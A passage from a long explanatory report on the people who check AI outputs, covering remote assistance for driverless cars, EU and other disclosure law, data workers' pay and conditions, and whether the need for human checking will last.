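Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to open an investigation. His report found no federal standards for remote assistance, although the agency had attached training and reporting requirements to a permit it gave Zoox. Markey had also introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). These categories don't cover requests for help that a remote assistant answers quickly.

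When Markey wrote his letters, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States. California has gone further on training and licensing. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules include licensing qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, and wider reporting on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles.

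None of these reports records how often people help. The DMV counts a vehicle as immobilised only if it needs "manual intervention", which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains as a person driving the car, or a remote driver supporting one that has no manual controls. The Public Utilities Commission counts stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Neither definition seems to cover an assistant getting a car past a blockage in 20 seconds, so regulators see only the cases where help came late or failed.

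The DMV used to require companies to report each "disengagement", meaning any time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. The department dropped this requirement because the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. They were also hard to interpret. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while the company had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the two figures counted the same thing.

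A state bill, SB 1246, proposed requiring companies to maintain enough capacity to help the largest number of cars that might need it at once, which would address what went wrong in the power cut. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246*, it would also require remote drivers to be in the United States. That rule would affect the agents in the Philippines only if they count as drivers, the question Koopman raises. The DMV has moved its definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" closer to the industry's after companies objected to its first draft.

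The Public Utilities Commission is also revising its rules, but *Track 1A Decision*, the proposal one of its commissioners published in September (Baker, 2026), doesn't cover remote assistance.

Regulators have acted more firmly on what they can see on the road. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. It called them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Anyone driving past could have seen these incidents, but the DMV would have to ask Waymo how many times an assistant in Manila or Michigan had prevented a similar one.

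### Five kinds of law and one invoice

Europe has more rules that might reveal an outsourced checker. They might show, for example, that a French company selling an invoice reader to firms across the EU uses a vendor in Antananarivo to check the doubtful cases.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Ordinary invoice-reading software isn't high-risk, so its maker doesn't have to document any human oversight. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply to cars either, because the EU regulates them separately.

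If the French company also sells software that ranks job applicants, the duties are much stricter. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the employer who uses it to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles are mainly about the recruiter who sees the ranking, and they hardly fit a worker in Antananarivo who corrects a date on a CV before the software ranks anyone.

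The company must also keep the technical documentation described in Article 11 and Annex IV, including how the system works and an assessment of the oversight it needs. A conscientious company would mention the corrections there, but the required contents don't include who employs the checkers, which country they are in or how many outputs they change. Authorities can demand the documentation, but customers can't. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software.

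(Article 50 requires companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. There is no matching duty to tell them when a person is doing the work of a supposed machine.)

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Companies that make such decisions must explain the logic involved. A human checker can reduce what a company has to disclose, because a decision that a person has properly reviewed isn't solely automated. European regulators say the review must be meaningful and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so someone who approves an item every six seconds would probably not qualify. A company that relies on human review to fall outside Article 22 would have to show the regulator who its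 reviewers are and what they do, even if it has never mentioned them to customers.

The GDPR's data-sharing rules are more useful for the invoice. When a company collects people's personal data, it must tell them who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient, and whether it will leave the EU for a country such as Madagascar, whose data protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask are entitled to the recipients' actual names, unless the company can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

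If the clerk's name is on the invoice, the clerk could ask the French company who had received it, and should get the name of the vendor in Antananarivo. This is the only one of the five kinds of law that gives an ordinary person a way to find an outsourced checker, but it works only if the clerk thinks to ask. The answer would include the vendor's name but might not include whether the vendor checks invoices or runs the help desk, and it wouldn't include a review rate. An invoice with only company details isn't personal data. The court ruled in June 2023 that a company's own employees don't count as recipients when they handle data on its instructions, so a checker whom the company employs directly may never appear in the answer.

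The EU's Platform Work Directive covers the workers instead of the data. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must declare their workers to the authorities in the country where the work is done, and provide figures on their number, hours and income. They must also name any intermediaries they use. This would be a real advance for a French platform with workers in France, such as Foule Factory. But the directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it would not cover the African workers who checked invoices through IsAHit, even though the platform is based in Paris. The figures also don't have to show which AI products the workers check.

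The International Labour Organization (ILO) could reach further, because nearly every country is a member. In June 2025 its annual conference decided to draft a binding convention on platform work, along with a recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The drafts cover people who work online as well as drivers and couriers. An ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one couldn't be in force before mid-2027. It also deals with working conditions, so a labour inspector in Antananarivo might use it to find out what a checker earns, but wouldn't need to know whose invoices the checker was reviewing.

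The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses at their suppliers and act on them. In early 2026, lawmakers narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. These companies don't have to comply until July 2029. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are big enough to be covered. They would have to examine the vendors where abuses are most likely, but they wouldn't have to publish a list of those vendors.

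Since 2017, a similar law in France has required companies with at least 5,000 employees in the country, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish a plan for preventing abuses. The start-ups that send work to Madagascar are far too small for either law to apply to them.

These rules share a gap. Product laws treat a human check as a safety feature, so officials may learn that it exists without learning who does it. Labour laws cover the worker, but mostly apply only within one country or only to the vendor. An official in Paris could have a complete description of the software, and one in Antananarivo a complete list of the vendor's staff, without either knowing that the two are connected. The GDPR partly closes the gap because its duties follow the data abroad, but it protects the person named on an invoice rather than the worker who reads it.

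### Trade secrets and the fear of asking for help

Companies have two objections to revealing more. The first is that competitors would benefit. Waymo told Markey that the frequency of requests would give rivals "deep insights" into its engineering progress and growth plans. This is plausible because a falling rate would show how fast the software was improving and how cheaply Waymo could add cars.

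Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for hiding where the checkers are or who employs them than for hiding how often they assist. All seven companies told Markey which country their assistants work in, and most named the state or city. Waymo has also published the number of its agents. Companies can also keep the frequency of assistance from the public without keeping it from regulators. Waymo objected partly because a public letter offered no legal protection, and Aurora offered Markey's office a confidential briefing. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets can limit what a company discloses but don't justify refusing all information.

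Requiring companies to report more confidential information could reduce what the public sees. Waymo warned the Public Utilities Commission that it might no longer be able to keep its passenger safety plan public if the plan had to include much more about its internal operations. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the sensitive numbers in a separate report.

The second objection is that disclosure could discourage companies from using human checks. If officials published a table of how often each company's cars request help, the companies with the most cautious settings might look the worst. A car might request help whenever its confidence is below 98 percent, which produces ten requests per 1,000 miles. If engineers lower the threshold to 90 percent and requests fall to four, the company moves up the table, but its cars now handle six situations per 1,000 miles without the help they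 would previously have requested. For the same reason, May Mobility is reasonable to worry that the numbers aren't comparable, and the DMV's experience with disengagements supports that worry.

This is a good argument against publishing the request rate alone. Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the driving plan, which would help separate cautious cars from incapable ones. A regulator could add a third number, the count of errors both after a person gave advice and after the car proceeded without requesting it. Lowering the threshold would then improve the request rate but probably worsen the error count.

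The objection is weaker if a company would only have to tell customers that people check some outputs, and in which countries. In the earlier example, a mistake costs $5, a check costs 3 cents, and 2 percent of outputs are still wrong after a check. Checking an output with a 5 percent chance of error saves 12 cents, because it cuts the expected cost from 25 cents to 13, including the check. A company that makes a million such checks a year would lose $120,000 by dropping them to avoid the disclosure. It would drop them only if it expected to lose more than that from customers leaving once they knew, and in that case customers have a strong interest in knowing.

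## Who the workers are and how they are treated

With better disclosure, a customer might learn that someone in another country checks their invoices, but not what that person earns or what happens to them if they work too slowly. Most of what outsiders know about these workers' pay and treatment comes from researchers, unions and journalists who have asked them.

### How many checkers there are

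The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) gives the largest estimate of the online workforce, between 154 and 435 million gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the world's labour force. Online gig work means short jobs that people find through a website or app and do entirely online. It includes tagging photographs, but also translating brochures and designing logos.

The two ends of the range come from different methods. For the lower figure, the researchers added up registered accounts on online work platforms. They had published numbers for about 60 percent of the platforms and used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. The total was about 282 million accounts. Surveyed workers used an average of 1.83 platforms each, so the researchers divided the total by 1.83 to get 154 million people. Many of these people may never have done a task. The same chapter gives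 the number of active workers as 52 million in one place and 60 million in another. An earlier study estimated that only 8.6 percent of registered workers were active, which would leave about 13 million.

For the upper figure, the team used a survey that pops up when people mistype a web address or follow a dead link. In 17 low- and middle-income countries, 7,015 people completed it, and 956 of them were online gig workers. The researchers scaled the results up to each country's internet users and then to neighbouring countries. For North America they added 22 million, half of a number from a 2016 study. The estimate counts someone who did a single task in the past year the same as someone who works full-time. When the researchers checked their method against Vietnam's labour force survey, it gave a similar number of people with gig work as a main activity, but more than four times as many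 gig workers overall.

Both figures include millions of freelancers who have nothing to do with AI and leave out many data workers. For example, the workers in India who correct shopping carts for shops without tills work shifts for an employer, so they don't need a platform account and would probably answer no to the survey's question. Even if someone knew what fraction of platform workers were verifiers, they couldn't use it to calculate the total number of verifiers from the 154 million figure.

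No good count of verifiers exists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, estimates that the makers of the largest AI models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, refers to millions, but that figure covers AI of every kind. Neither figure separates checking from labelling, and many people do both. Someone on UHRS, Microsoft's platform for small tasks, might rate search results one day and transcribe speech the next. A useful count would measure the hours spent on each type of task, and only the vendors and their clients have records of those hours.

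### Hourly pay and unpaid hours

The study by the union and TechEquity is the closest thing to a survey of verifiers. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Many rated search results or chatbot answers, but the sample also includes content moderators, writers and data labelers. The report doesn't give separate results for each group.

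The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received any pay for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week lower the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight lower it to $11.76. About a quarter of respondents received no pay for training, and 53 percent received none for the tests they took to qualify for a job.

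Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the vendor Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state's minimum wage was $13.75. With 29 paid hours a week, about half an hour of unpaid waiting would bring his real hourly pay below the minimum.

(Twenty-two respondents had worked out their own hourly pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do this calculation, so the result can't be extended to the other 138.)

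Pay in Egypt is far lower, but the hourly rate compares better with local wages. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues posted a questionnaire as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker and collected 639 complete responses. Workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour on platforms, compared with a national average of $1.01, but they earned $58.76 a month, less than half the minimum wage of about $147.

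The monthly comparison is misleading because these people spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. At $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month, more than the minimum wage and slightly more than the average Egyptian salary of $195. But few people can get 40 hours. Work arrives unpredictably, and for the largest group of respondents, earnings varied a lot from month to month. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while 4 percent had earned over $300, so a few busy workers raise the average.

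(The earnings data have problems of their own. The report also gives average earnings over three months as $49 for women and $54 for men, which can only fit the other figures if these are monthly averages.)

Egyptian workers also have trouble collecting their pay. One described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to send payment for UHRS tasks to PayPal, then waiting until the start of the next month for the money to reach a card. In the survey, 120 people had used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them.

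This study, too, mixes many kinds of work. UHRS was the most commonly used platform, and its tasks include judging the relevance of results. This is verification if a trained model produced the results. But respondents also tested apps and were paid to like YouTube videos.

Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, followed platform workers in Bangladesh over eight months, interviewing 34 people and observing about 60 hours of classes at training centres. Abdullah, one of three workers they portray in detail, left a clothes shop that paid $100 a month because he saw no future there. He now does data entry, annotation and design for up to eight hours a day at a rented desk, and still needs a part-time job at a fuel station that pays $90 a month. His story shows that online work isn't always better than a local job. But only 15 of the 34 did any data annotation, and the paper doesn't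 list checking AI outputs among their roles.

The best-documented fall in pay is in Venezuela. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an excerpt from his book *Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) describes María, Rogelio and their two children, who lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and earned 18 cents for labelling street scenes. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day. The family's best day was in December 2020, when they earned $20, mostly by labelling objects in videos of apartments. A few months later the best-paid tasks had gone, and the family could no longer make the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their money.

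The family was doing preparation work, labelling images to train models. A verifier on the same platform would have been just as exposed to a sudden cut in rates, because the platform can change the price of any task. The case also shows why platforms' records can be wrong about who does the work. The whole family was working, including two children, but the platform's records might have shown only one adult with an account.

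Pay varies so widely within data work that an average would be misleading. In *An AI job boom*, Yang (2026) reports on her first ten interviews with workers in China and Australia. Specialists in rich countries could earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour, but such tasks were rare. Most of the people she interviewed did general labelling for as little as 6 Australian dollars a day.

### Education and employment status

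Data workers often have more education than their tasks require. Of the 671 Egyptians who answered the question about education, 496 had at least a bachelor's degree. One man in a focus group wondered whether to stop mentioning his engineering degree, because he thought it might lose him work. An American with a PhD said their vendor had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. In the Bangladeshi group, however, only eight of the 34 had a degree, and nine had only been to primary school.

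The workers' legal status depends on where they are and who hires them. In the US survey, 45 percent were part-time employees, 36 percent full-time employees and 19 percent independent contractors (23 percent elsewhere in the survey report). Contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Their median rate was $20.50 an hour, well above the $14.60 for part-time employees, but 56 percent were not paid for training, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. Only 23 percent of all respondents had health insurance through their employer.

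Raters who are employees may work for a staffing firm rather than the vendor itself. The vendor GlobalLogic, which rates AI answers for Google, employs some raters directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. One rater hired through a staffing firm said she had no holiday pay or sick leave, although GlobalLogic's own employees did.

According to GIZ's report, platforms in poorer countries mostly treat workers as independent contractors, while vendors with offices tend to use short contracts. Some Kenyan employers set contracts to end just before workers would qualify for regular benefits. Egypt's 2025 labour law doesn't mention platforms, so someone who works 30 hours a week on Clickworker has no Egyptian employer to hold responsible. Yang's interviewees lacked even contractor status, and the platforms called them "users", as though they were customers.

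### Time limits and suspensions

Of the US respondents, 69 percent had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, when the video might last three hours. If the worker took ten minutes, Telus paid for five, which at $14 an hour reduces the effective wage to $7.

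That task was content moderation, but the same rule applies to verification. A former worker for Outlier had two hours to get a chatbot to produce something it shouldn't, and earned nothing if every attempt failed. This is an odd way to pay for a safety test, because it is also useful to learn that a chatbot resisted every attack for two hours.

Some raters said they couldn't use their own judgement even when they had time. Andrew Lauzon, who reviews AI answers for Google at GlobalLogic, said supervisors told workers to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they didn't know something, rather than spend an hour on research. Reviewers may therefore consult a chatbot because their employer wants them to, as well as to save effort.

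Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the vendor Accenture, has one of the few jobs in the study that are clearly live checking. Her team corrects text from an AI tool before the client receives it. She said writers spent about a quarter of their day answering complaints about errors, because the client wanted proof that its own tool had introduced them. The writers had to search old versions to find the source of each error, although they were responsible for fixing it either way.

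Only 14 percent of respondents said their employer had made the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified violation and got it back only because a manager who liked their work intervened.

(The report also states that 87 percent of respondents "regularly" get tasks they haven't been trained for. That seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". About 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more, which is still a serious problem for anyone relying on the checks.)

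In Bangladesh, clients control workers mainly through reviews. Workers said that any rating below five stars pushes them down the search results, though a client may mean four stars as a compliment. Several did extra work for free because they were afraid of a bad review.

### Distress and where it comes from

The most severe harm reported in this literature comes from content moderation. GIZ's report describes moderators with post-traumatic stress, depression, insomnia and suicidal thoughts after viewing killings and child abuse, sometimes for 12 hours a day. Some former moderators at GIZ's consultations said they still struggled with ordinary social life.

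These findings may not apply to people who check AI outputs. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compares 19 content moderators in the United States with 26 people in technology support and data labelling. The two groups had similar incomes and working hours, but the moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, far more than the others. Someone who corrects invoices all day has a job much more like the second group's.

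Raters are somewhere in between, because users can ask a chatbot about anything. In the US survey, 70 percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11 percent believed they would lose their job if they refused. A contractor on Google projects described queues of tasks about suicide, mutilation and the sexual abuse of children, which workers at first couldn't decline. Of the survey respondents, 62 percent had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1 percent had a limit on the time they spent on such content.

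Other distress comes from the working conditions rather than the content. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk, said she and others left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 am when good jobs appeared. Yang's interviewees had eye strain and back pain from long hours of labelling, and Amazon's video reviewers also complained of eye problems. For verification alone, there is better evidence of strain from speed, screens and insecure income than of trauma. No study in this group measured how common either is among verifiers.

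### Who answers the questions

Most of these studies reached workers through a channel that could affect the answers.

| Study | Place | People | How the researchers reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | United States | 160 surveyed, 15 interviewed | union members, social media, worker networks |
| Raymond and colleagues | Egypt | 639 complete questionnaires | tasks on two platforms |
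| Rahman and Sultana | Bangladesh | 34 interviewed | training centres, charities, social media |
| Posada | mostly Venezuela | 38 interviewed | online, during the pandemic |
| Yang | China and Australia | 10 interviewed so far | not stated |

A union's contacts are likely to include a higher share of people with complaints than the workforce as a whole. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the questionnaire behind the US study, stated that one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power". People who were content with their jobs had less reason to spend ten minutes on it, though this doesn't make the answers false.

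The size of this effect is unknown, but incomes in two US samples show how much the results depend on who takes part. The union's median respondent would earn $22,620 a year from data work, while more than half of the support and labelling group in *I've Seen Enough* earned over $90,000. Some of that gap must come from the technology support staff in the second sample, and neither group is large enough to represent the country.

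Because the Egyptian survey recruited through a platform, it could reach only people who still had an account and were looking for tasks. It missed people who had given up because the pay was too low and people the platform had banned, but also people with a good full-time job at a vendor.

Accounts from training centres have their own bias, because students have paid for a course they hope will lead somewhere and trainers' income depends on that hope. The Bangladeshi researchers still heard plenty of criticism, including from five people cheated by fake training programmes.

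Some projects put workers in charge of the research. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries, including Kenya, Syria and Venezuela, studied their own workplaces and reported the results in essays, films and comics. Colleagues may tell these workers things they wouldn't tell a professor. Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon takes its title from a worker who said they wouldn't accept annotation tasks if they had another job. But the project aimed to change conditions as well as document them, most of its reports concern moderation or labelling, and 19 inquiries can't show how common a problem is.

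Employers make independent evidence hard to collect. Besides being bound by confidentiality agreements, some workers fear getting in trouble just for asking questions. According to Fortune (2025), a team leader among Google's raters said GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on its internal "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay. Researchers therefore mostly have to reach workers through unions and private groups. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, surveyed Kenyan data workers through the messaging channel of a workers' collective.

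Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on digital gig work and repeatedly found complaints about low pay, unpaid time and suspensions without notice. These problems are therefore very unlikely to be confined to a few angry people. The review can't show how common they are, because studies that recruit in similar ways tend to miss the same people. The reviewers also point out that not all of the work on these platforms concerns AI.

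### The case for the work

Many workers would object to losing these jobs. In the US survey, 34 percent of respondents had a disability, and others were looking after children or relatives. One contractor had caught Covid three times while working on a university campus and could no longer risk going in. Someone in that position may prefer a flexible job at home to a better-paid one in an office. A Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company fixed a few things.

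In Bangladesh, online work also carries prestige. Shamim, a designer who had dropped out of university after his father's death, valued it partly because local employers often hire through family connections and clients abroad don't. Habib began by renting a computer in a cyber cafe for 10 to 12 hours a day. He now runs a training centre and has five people working under him.

*Working Without Borders*, the youth employment coalition S4YE's summary of a World Bank study, argues that gig work helps development. The work is flexible enough for women, young people, migrants and disabled people whom other employers neglect, and it can teach digital skills that lead to better jobs. It also brings foreign currency into poor countries. Bangladesh's government promotes platform work as a national priority, and several governments in Southeast Asia treat AI services as a source of growth. On this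 view, a campaign that shames companies into bringing the work home would help people in rich countries at the expense of people in Nairobi or Dhaka.

A boycott could put workers out of work, as earlier closures did. The platform Remotasks shut thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024, and one of the Kenyan researchers in the Data Workers' Inquiry documented the harm to the people who lost them. Over a thousand workers at Sama lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with the company.

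Conditions can be better than the worst accounts suggest. GIZ's report, which is highly critical of the industry, finds that vendors specialising in AI data offer more training and clearer communication than platforms do, but also supervise workers more closely. In 2023, Google's search raters won a pay rise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Accenture employees who handle Google's help pages won a union contract with guaranteed remote work, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that records keystrokes and mouse movements.

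The weakest part of the development case is the promise of a better job later. Confidentiality agreements make it hard to put the work on a CV, as one American rater pointed out, and Rahman and Sultana recorded 14 cases in which clients restricted what workers could show in their portfolios. Habib said most people drop out within the first five or six years. Shamim had done the work for a few years and still didn't earn enough to marry. In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, Casilli (2023) warns that platforms can reproduce the risks of informal work already familiar to people in poorer countries, and doubts that cooperation between companies and governments will be enough to prevent this.

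Yang found that some companies recruit disabled people through local government schemes because they often have no other job options and so are less likely to quit. Among the US respondents, 34 percent had a disability, but only three of the 42 who answered a question about special arrangements at work had any.

### What to compare the pay with

Whether all this amounts to exploitation depends partly on what the work is compared with, and the easiest comparison is the local wage. Platform workers in Egypt earn $1.22 an hour while they have tasks to do, compared with a local wage of $1.01. This is good evidence that many workers are better off with the work than without it.

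But people can be better off and still be exploited. Suppose a man is drowning and the only boat owner nearby demands his house in return for a rescue. He is right to accept, and he may be grateful, but the boat owner has still taken unfair advantage of him. María and Rogelio told Posada that they were grateful for the income, but they could have been grateful even if the pay was unfair, because their country's economy had collapsed and almost any payment in dollars would have beaten the local wage.

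A living wage is a stricter standard because it must be enough for a full-time worker to cover a household's basic costs. A Telus worker in Richmond, Virginia, worked eight hours a day for $14 an hour and said they were below the poverty line. A quarter of the US respondents relied on public assistance. The standard suits people who depend on the job, such as a reviewer on the night shift in an Indian office. It's harder to apply to someone who rates search results for three hours a week, since no reasonable hourly rate would make that a living. A platform can also pay a living wage by the hour and still leave people poor by offering too few hours.

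The third comparison is between the worker's pay and the value the work adds. In the earlier example, checking an output with a 5 percent chance of error cut the expected loss from 25 cents to 10, so the check was worth 15 cents to a company that paid 3 cents for it. At 60 checks an hour, the work adds $9 of value and the company pays $1.80 in fees. If the vendor paid the worker $1.22 of those fees, the worker would receive about 14 percent of the value.

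A low share of the value doesn't prove that workers are exploited, although it sounds unfair. When many people can do the same check, competition will push the price well below what the check is worth to the buyer. Whether workers could refuse a bad offer matters more, and most of the people in these studies had few alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that clients would pay more. A Bangladeshi freelancer posed as an American by connecting remotely to a friend's computer in the United States and using the friend's phone number and bank details. He said he earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. An Egyptian worker claimed that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. These are individual accounts, and the freelancer wasn't necessarily checking AI outputs. But if his account is accurate, his low pay as a Bangladeshi can't have been due to the quality of his work.

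For most checkers, comparing their pay with the local wage shows whether the job is worth taking, and comparing it with a living wage shows whether they can depend on it. Only the value of their work, together with how free they are to refuse it, bears directly on whether someone is taking advantage of them. Some practices in these studies are unfair by any of these three standards. A company that sets a five-minute limit for a ten-minute task and keeps the result gets five minutes of unpaid work, whatever the local wage in Cairo or Missouri.

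Vendors usually don't disclose the price the client pays. The union and TechEquity want them to tell workers this price, along with the wage. A checker earning $1.22 an hour could then find out whether the vendor was charging $2 or $20 for that hour.

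## Whether AI will go on needing human checkers

Higher hourly pay helps checkers only while there is demand for their work. Tubaro and colleagues argue that short-term measures will do if that demand is temporary, but that governments need to rethink labour conditions more thoroughly if it lasts. In 2020 they concluded that it would last.

### The case for permanence

Some people argue that companies will always need humans to check AI outputs, whichever method of machine learning their engineers use. They reason that every AI system gets some outputs wrong, and that new errors replace the old ones because companies keep selling AI to new kinds of users and conditions keep changing. In their view, only people can tell whether an output is right.

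Gray and Suri's paradox of automation's last mile supports the claim about new errors, but they also argue that the labour markets that form around new tasks later disappear. Human checking could therefore continue indefinitely even if every particular checking job is temporary. Someone in Antananarivo might lose their invoice work in the same year that a vendor in another country starts hiring people who can read X-rays.

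AI still makes mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

But a mistake creates a job only if looking for it is worth the money. In the earlier example, where a mistake costs $5 and a check costs 3 cents, checking stops paying once the software's chance of error falls below 2.6 percent, even though some outputs are still wrong. The argument therefore holds only if enough outputs stay risky, and reviewers are accurate enough, for checking to pay.

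Tubaro wrote in 2025 that demand for data work showed no sign of shrinking. She cited a business forecast that the market will grow about 29 percent a year, from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.10 billion in 2030. The forecast covers labelling as well as checking, and it measures money rather than the number of workers.

Tubaro and colleagues' conclusion depends on AI continuing to learn from data by statistical methods and on investors staying enthusiastic. Both conditions have held so far. Another of their reasons, that people do some tasks more cheaply than AI, looks less secure. They also expected to find a lasting need before they began their fieldwork, and they acknowledge that they weren't testing this as a hypothesis. Their interviews are good evidence that people were checking AI outputs in 2018, but they can't show that this work will continue until 2038.

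### The case that it is temporary

Some people expect the work to disappear because corrections are used to train the model. When a reviewer changes an invoice total from €7,480 to €1,480, engineers add the photograph and the right total to the training data, and the next version reads creased digits better. Fewer invoices then fall below the confidence threshold, so the company sends fewer to people, and they expect a cheap model to check the rest eventually.

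Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a "Codifier's Curse" that workers face in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) In their model, an hour of expert checking earns a wage but also produces data that makes the expert's job cheaper to automate. Experts would do better to stop once checking loses them more in future wages than it earns them now. But they can't coordinate, and one who refuses alone loses the wage while the others supply the data. An outsourced checker is in an even weaker position, because a platform can give a refused task to someone else within minutes.

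Companies report progress, as Amazon did with Just Walk Out and Motional did with its cars, but neither of the two published how often a person steps in now, the figure that would settle the question.

Corrections also have diminishing returns. Suppose a company has 1,000 corrections and an error rate of 8 percent, and the error rate halves whenever the stock of corrections grows tenfold. Getting to 4 percent takes 9,000 new corrections, getting to 2 percent another 90,000, and getting to 1 percent another 900,000. By that last step, reviewers need at least 50 random checks on average to find one error, so they would have to make at least 45 million checks. At 3 cents each, those would cost at least $1.35 million, and many companies would stop before then.

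However, software can improve without corrections from a company's own reviewers. Vision-language models already read invoices without special training, so an invoice company can lower its error rate by buying a newer model. Its reviewers may then lose work to a system they didn't help train.

### Checks per output, total checks and pay

The two sides can mean different quantities when they discuss whether AI will "need" people. The number of checks per output can fall while the total number of checks rises, and neither number determines what a checker earns or has to know.

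Suppose a company processes a million invoices a month and people check 5 percent of them, or 50,000. A few years later people check only 1 percent, but the company processes ten million invoices a month, so they check 100,000. An engineer looking at the review rate and a vendor looking at the total could both truthfully report on the need for review, though the engineer would say it had fallen by 80 percent and the vendor that it had doubled. The total rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the review rate falls, and here output grew tenfold while the rate fell fivefold.

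*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for the number of checks per output to fall. It models work as a sequence of steps that a person or a machine must complete. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, with a person checking only the draft report, so that one check covers all three steps.

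A simple version of the calculation shows when this pays. Suppose each check takes five minutes and catches every failure, and the AI redoes failed work for free. If the AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking the three steps separately takes an average of

3 × 5/0.9 = 16.7 minutes

and checking only the end of the chain takes

5/0.9³ = 6.9 minutes

If the AI is right only half the time, the separate checks take 30 minutes and the chain takes 40, because most chains fail somewhere and have to start again. The chain becomes faster once the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time. A fairly small improvement in AI can therefore remove two of the three checks at once, rather than gradually shortening all three.

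Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people hand to AI tend to be next to each other, both in documented business processes and in task lists for American occupations. This fits their theory, but it doesn't show how many checks people make.

The theory also assumes that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only wrote it or also chose and analysed the data. That seems optimistic, since a well-written report can rest on the wrong data. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes this problem in science, where AI makes plausible text easy to produce but readers must follow the argument to establish that it is reliable. If longer chains of AI steps take longer to check, companies will save less by using them.

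The effect on pay is harder to predict. If a model took over 95,000 of the 100,000 monthly checks at the company in the earlier example, and specialists did the remaining 5,000 for $2 each, the company would spend $10,000 a month on human checks. It spent $1,500 when people did 50,000 at 3 cents each. Spending on people would rise more than sixfold, while the number of human checks would fall by 90 percent. A market that grows in dollars, as in the forecast Tubaro cites, may still employ far fewer people.

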